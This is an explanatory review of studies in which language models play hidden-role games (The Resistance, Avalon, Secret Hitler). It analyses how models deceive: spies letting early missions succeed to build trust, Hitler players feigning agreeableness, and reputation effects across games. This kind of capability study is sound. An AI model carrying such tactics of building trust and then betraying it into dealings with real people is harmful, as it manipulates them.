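Being suspicious of every team doesn't help the Resistance. Qwen2.5-3B's Resistance players rejected nearly every team, including 93% of the clean ones, and had the lowest Resistance rating of the ten models. When the model played against itself, its spies won all 60 games, possibly because the spies win after five rejected teams in a row under the usual rules of The Resistance.

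Spies also have to coordinate with each other. A spy leader needs at least one spy on the team, and GPT-5-mini's spy leaders included one in all 53 of their proposals. Gemma3-4B's did so only 44% of the time, less often than a leader choosing at random. When two spies are on the same team, one fail card is enough, and a second gives away extra information. On a team of two, two fail cards expose both spies to everyone.

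In a separate experiment, GPT-5-mini made this mistake when it followed its own advice. It wrote a strategy guide from the rules alone, advising spies to fail every mission that included both of them. With the guide, both spies failed the same mission 38 times, up from 15 without it, and they won one game out of 60, down from a third.

Discussion matters less here than in Werewolf. When He and colleagues removed it, the spies' win rate rose 11 points, from 59% to 70%, compared with 17 points for the wolves. Players who can't talk can still see who proposed which team, how everyone voted and whether the mission succeeded.

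### Reputation from one game to the next

In all of these experiments, the players started each game as strangers, whereas people who play Avalon together often know one another's habits. *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026) gave language models a similar familiarity with one another. The study covers 188 games, all played by copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.1. In the main series, five players named Alice, Bob, Charlie, Diana and Eve played 50 games in a row, with new random roles each time.

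After each game, the program revealed everyone's role. Each player then wrote a short assessment of its own play and a comment on each of the others. In the next game, each player could read its last three self-assessments and all its comments on the other players.

The players used these notes, referring to earlier games 105 times over the 50 games, or about twice a game. In game 23, for example, Eve preferred Alice and Bob for the first mission because that pair had usually played cautiously. By game 35, Bob was warning that "anchoring off past games can be a trap".

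Ellawela measured reputation by counting approving words such as "trustworthy" and "straightforward" in the comments. After 20 games, Alice had 76, Diana 63, Charlie 49, Bob 42 and Eve 29. Over the remaining games, Alice and Diana, who had the best reputations, together took 150 places on approved teams, 46% more than the 103 that Bob and Eve took. The difference was still 38% when Ellawela left out the places that leaders gave themselves.

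### Remembered conduct or remembered roles?

These reputations may have little to do with how each player behaved. The players wrote their comments after learning everyone's role, and the role strongly affected the words they chose. They called Bob straightforward 27 times after games in which he was good, and never after games in which he was evil. For Alice, the counts were 28 and 1. Someone who has just learned that Bob was evil is unlikely to call him straightforward, whatever he did. Ellawela instead takes the difference as a sign that the players recognised different styles of good and evil play.

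A player who drew good roles more often would therefore receive more praise. Each player draws a good role in 60% of games on average, or 12 of the first 20. By chance alone, the luckiest of five players would typically draw one in about 15 of those games and the unluckiest in about 9. If praise were proportional to the number of good roles, the luckiest player would get about 1.7 times as much as the unluckiest. Alice got 2.6 times as much as Eve, so luck with roles could explain part of the gap but probably not all of it.

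The rest could come from feedback, in which a player with good notes gets more invitations, goes on more successful missions and earns more praise. This could happen without any difference in character, and the players had little scope to differ in character because all five ran on the same model with the same instructions. They differed only in their names, notes, roles and speaking order.

A good reputation also couldn't show who was safe to invite, because the program drew new roles for every game. At the start of game 21, Alice was as likely to be evil as Eve, so a leader who preferred Alice for the first mission had no better chance of picking a team without evil players. Memories of earlier games could still help if they showed how GPT-5.1 tends to behave when it is evil, but that would apply equally to all five players.

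Two changes would help separate conduct from roles. Players could write their comments before the program reveals the roles, which would remove the hindsight. Researchers could also swap the notes about Alice and Eve halfway through a series. If Eve then received the invitations, the notes would be the cause. This test would need many series, because each of the 50 games depended on the last. Together they form a single history, and Eve might have been the favored player in a second run.

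Ellawela also ran 60 games with memory and 60 without, each with five to ten players. The evil side won 40 of the games with memory and 48 of those without. Memory may have helped the good side a little, but the difference could easily be luck.

### Spies who wait

Within a single game, a spy can build trust by letting an early mission succeed, since the spies need only three failures out of five missions to win. The first mission is a good one to let pass because it has only two members, so a fail card would immediately expose a lone spy to its partner.

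A successful mission should reassure the other players less if they think the spies are willing to wait before sabotaging. Take a Resistance player left off the first team, for whom the chance that both members are innocent starts at 17%. If spies always sabotage, a success proves that both are innocent. If a team with a spy on it lets the first mission succeed a third of the time, the chance rises to only 38%. If such a team does so three-quarters of the time, it rises to 21%, and the player has learned very little. Light and colleagues' scripted Servants had no defence against spies who wait, because when two teams looked equally safe, they preferred the one that overlapped with the last successful team.

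Ellawela found that GPT-5.1 used this tactic more when it was set to reason more before answering. Evil players let early missions pass in 27 of 76 five-player games (36%) at the low reasoning setting, and in 9 of 12 (75%) at the medium and high settings combined. In one of the medium games, Eve let the first and third missions succeed before she sabotaged one.

The difference is probably real, although 12 games are too few to say how large it is. The tactic shows no sign of increasing steadily with effort, since it appeared in five of six games at medium effort and four of six at high. Ellawela doesn't compare how often evil players won at each setting, so it is unclear whether the tactic helped them. The Assassin identified Merlin more often with more reasoning, but it had only three or four chances at each setting.

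Patient spies exploit the trust they have built in the current game. It is less clear whether they can also exploit a reputation from earlier games. Alice's good reputation got her onto more teams, and in about 40% of games she would have been evil and could have used those places for sabotage. Comparing the evil side's win rate in those games with its rate when Eve was evil would show whether a good reputation helps an evil player.

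### Secret Hitler: when a bad result proves nothing

In Avalon, a fail card proves that a traitor was on the team, but Secret Hitler offers no such proof. A five-player game has three liberals, one fascist and Hitler, and in a game this small the fascist and Hitler know each other. Each round, a president nominates a chancellor, and everyone votes yes or no on the pair. If the vote passes, the president draws three policy cards, discards one and passes two to the chancellor, who enacts one of them.

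The standard deck has 11 fascist cards and 6 liberal ones, so the president's first draw is all fascist 24% of the time. An honest government must then enact a fascist policy. A fascist president can claim the same bad luck, and nobody else sees the discarded card.

The liberals win by enacting five liberal policies or killing Hitler. Some presidents gain the power to kill a player as more fascist policies pass. The fascists win by enacting six fascist policies. They also win immediately if the players elect Hitler chancellor after three fascist policies have passed, so a single yes vote can then lose the game for the liberals. Rejecting every government is also risky, because after three rejections in a row the top policy card in the deck takes effect.

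Bauer (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game*, had one language model play with four scripted players. Each scripted player kept a score for every other player, updated it based on their actions, such as the policies they enacted, and cooperated more with high-scoring players. Each model played at least 100 games. The human figures come from games among experienced players on a website.

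| Player | Wins as liberal | Wins as fascist | Wins as Hitler |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Distill 70B | 50% | 59% | 97% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 50% | 48% | 86% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41% | 33% | 85% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41% | 24% | 80% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 28% | 44% | 86% |
| People | 45% | 58% | 55% |

The fascist and Hitler win or lose together, so human players win about equally often in either role, but the models did far better as Hitler. Bauer's explanation is that Hitler's best strategy is to act like an agreeable liberal until someone nominates him, which is how these models tend to behave anyway. The fascist has to mislead the other players more actively.

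The scripted opponents probably helped as well. A player who rewards others for their record is easily fooled by a Hitler who enacts liberal policies and waits, and a patient spy exploits the same weakness in Avalon. People might be harder to fool, so the 97% doesn't necessarily mean better play than the human 55%.

### Comparing votes with those of experts

Bauer also gave models and scripted players situations from the late stages of human games and checked how often they voted as the human expert had. A player following fixed rules matched the expert 86.7% of the time, while Llama 3.1 70B matched 59.7%. Choosing randomly between the two possible answers would match half the time, so Llama did little better than chance. (Bauer's abstract has Llama 3.1 70B, but the list of tested models has Llama 3.3 70B instead.)

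The rule-based player's score is less impressive than it looks. As a liberal, it always votes yes. As a fascist, it votes yes only if the proposed government includes a member of its own side. If experts vote yes in most of these situations, a player that always votes yes will usually agree with them. Llama could score much lower by rejecting more governments, even if its reasons were better. Separate results for the situations where the expert voted no would show which players can tell a bad government from a good one.

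A model can also agree with experts and still vote badly. The experts won only 45% of their games as liberals, and an expert may have been wrong in any given situation. The measure is useful for showing whether a model votes like a skilled person, but it doesn't replace a comparison of results.

Bauer concludes that the models can't sustain deception, partly because their games were about 40% shorter than people's. This is weak evidence, because most of the human games had seven players rather than five, and a game also ends early when Hitler's deception works and he becomes chancellor. Better evidence is that models playing as fascists hurt their own side on average, according to a score that estimates which side is ahead after each action.

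### Does more reasoning help?

Neither asking the models to write out their reasoning before each decision nor letting them keep notes improved their results. In some settings, the fascist side's win rate fell by as much as 23.2%. Bauer suggests that written reasoning can leak secrets when a player has something to hide. The models reasoned before votes and card choices but wrote their chat messages directly, so it isn't clear how secrets would leak. The notes may have carried them into the chat.

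This seems to conflict with Ellawela's finding that GPT-5.1 deceived more patiently when it reasoned for longer, but the two studies tested different things. Ellawela increased a form of reasoning that GPT-5.1 had been trained to use, while Bauer mostly changed the instructions. Bauer's own results also favour models with such training, since the two that Bauer describes as reasoning models, R1 Distill 70B and Qwen 3 32B, had the highest overall win rates. Bauer credits model size instead, but Qwen 3 32B won more often than the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, and Gemma 3 27B won less often than Gemma 3 12B.

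All five of Bauer's models came out between December 2024 and April 2025, so they were more than a year old when the study appeared in May 2026. Bauer's conclusion that current systems are ineffective at long, complex manipulation therefore applies to an earlier generation. Running newer models through the same late-game situations would test whether it still holds, and would take little compute because each situation needs only a nomination and a vote rather than a whole game.
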